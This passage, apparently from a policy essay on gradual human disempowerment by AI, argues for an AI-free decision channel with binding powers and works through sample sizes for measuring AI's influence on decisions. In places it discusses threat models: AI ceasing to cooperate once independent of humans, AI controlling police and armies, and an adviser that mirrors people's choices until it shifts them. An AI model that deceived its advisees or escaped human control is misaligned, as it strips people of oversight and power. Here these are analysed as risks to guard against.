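Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism from a sociological perspective. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce each other but leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, which could slow those changes down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over its use. Jedlička also doubts that the process would look the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers very differently.

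This makes a smooth worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Resistance also needs some way to change the rules. The amendment Maggy Krell planned in California is the kind of reaction Jedlička expects, and an AI-free channel would give such movements a place to argue their case to people who aren't consulting AI about it. If resistance is strong, the channel may be less necessary, but it will also be easier to keep.

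### Comparing AI-free and AI-assisted decisions

An AI-free channel could also help by showing people how far AI is shifting their decisions while they can still respond. Measuring that shift takes far more decisions than one council makes. Suppose councils approve 50% of proposals without AI and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 390 decisions from each channel. A council that makes ten decisions a year without AI would need 39 years to supply its share.

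| Approval rate without AI | Approval rate with AI | Decisions needed in each channel | Years for one council at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 | 9 |
| 50% | 60% | 387 | 39 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 | 157 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,806 | 981 |

If 39 councils each made ten decisions a year with AI and ten without, pooling their results would let them detect a ten-point difference after one year. Pooling would also help reveal errors that one widely used model makes everywhere.

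For a fair comparison, however, decisions have to be assigned to the channels at random. If councils reserve their most important decisions, as the earlier tests recommend, they will be comparing decisions of unequal importance, such as library closures and parking permits. They could keep the reserved list for protection and randomly assign the decisions that narrowly miss it. They would also need to define "approve" in the same way, because a council that cuts a proposal in half has arguably both approved and rejected it.

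Measuring what participants think would be quicker than counting votes. A vote gives only a yes or a no, but each of a council's twelve members can privately rate their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, before and after the discussion. Suppose 50 councils consider the same model policy, such as one on AI in housing decisions, and a lottery assigns 25 of them to work without AI. That would be enough to detect an average shift of five points, assuming that ratings typically vary by 25 points, that members' first and second ratings are closely related (a correlation of 0.8), and that members of the same council influence each other moderately (a correlation of 0.1). Counting only votes might require hundreds of decisions in each channel.

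Opinions can shift without decisions changing, as the petition experiments showed. Opinion surveys would therefore work best as an early warning, alongside a slower count of actual decisions.

Even a large enough study could mislead in two ways. Finding no difference would not prove that people were still in control. Oberman's agreeable adviser, which recommends whatever people would have chosen, would produce the same result until its recommendations changed. A difference that shrinks over the years could mean that AI has become less biased, or that it has also influenced the AI-free group, whose members use AI the rest of the time. To tell these apart, researchers could give new participants a few cases from before ChatGPT's release and compare their answers with what councils decided then. This would be only a rough check, since people's values change for many other reasons.

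Someone also has to act on the findings. The councils could agree beforehand that if AI shifts opinion by more than five points in one direction, they will suspend the tool for that kind of decision until they understand why. Without such an agreement, officials who like the tool could easily explain the shift away as an improvement, which it sometimes would be.

### When the channel keeps real power

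A channel can be completely free of AI and still have no influence. In Britain, no bill becomes law without the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and one who tried today would probably lose the right to refuse. Parliament, by contrast, could refuse kings the taxes they needed, and over several centuries it used those refusals to win control of much else.

An AI-free channel similarly needs to make binding decisions. If it only advises, a minister can ignore its advice and follow a briefing from an AI system. The law on benefit claims could instead bar agencies from letting AI decide claims until parliament has approved this through the AI-free channel, and allow claimants to ask a court to overturn any AI decision made without that approval. Agencies would then have to follow the channel's decision even if nobody in government liked it.

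The members also have to use this power. If they approve every proposal, the proposals may all be good, or the members may have stopped checking them. Suppose careful members would change at least one proposal in ten. The chance that they would approve 30 in a row unchanged is at most about 4%, so a run that long should prompt someone outside the channel to investigate. The members shouldn't have a quota of changes to meet, because they could fill it with trivial ones.

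Finally, the channel has to control something that other people need, or they will find a way around it. AI companies currently need land, electricity, building permits and courts that enforce their contracts, all of which governments can withhold. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this kind of power when it argues that the remedies for disempowerment will be political, since humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

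It is unclear how long that will matter. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which AI stops benefiting from cooperation with humans once it no longer depends on them. Laws would still protect people if they continued to bind AI after that, but it is hard to see who would enforce them if AI also ran the police and the army. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about what happens when people's work loses its value, likewise argues that institutions alone won't be stable. It recommends technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible.

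If these arguments are right, an AI-free channel can't replace the bargaining power that people get from being needed, but it can help them use that power while they still have it. It would then make sense to use the channel first for decisions that determine what people can still withhold in twenty years, such as whether AI systems may own land and whether governments must still rely on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.
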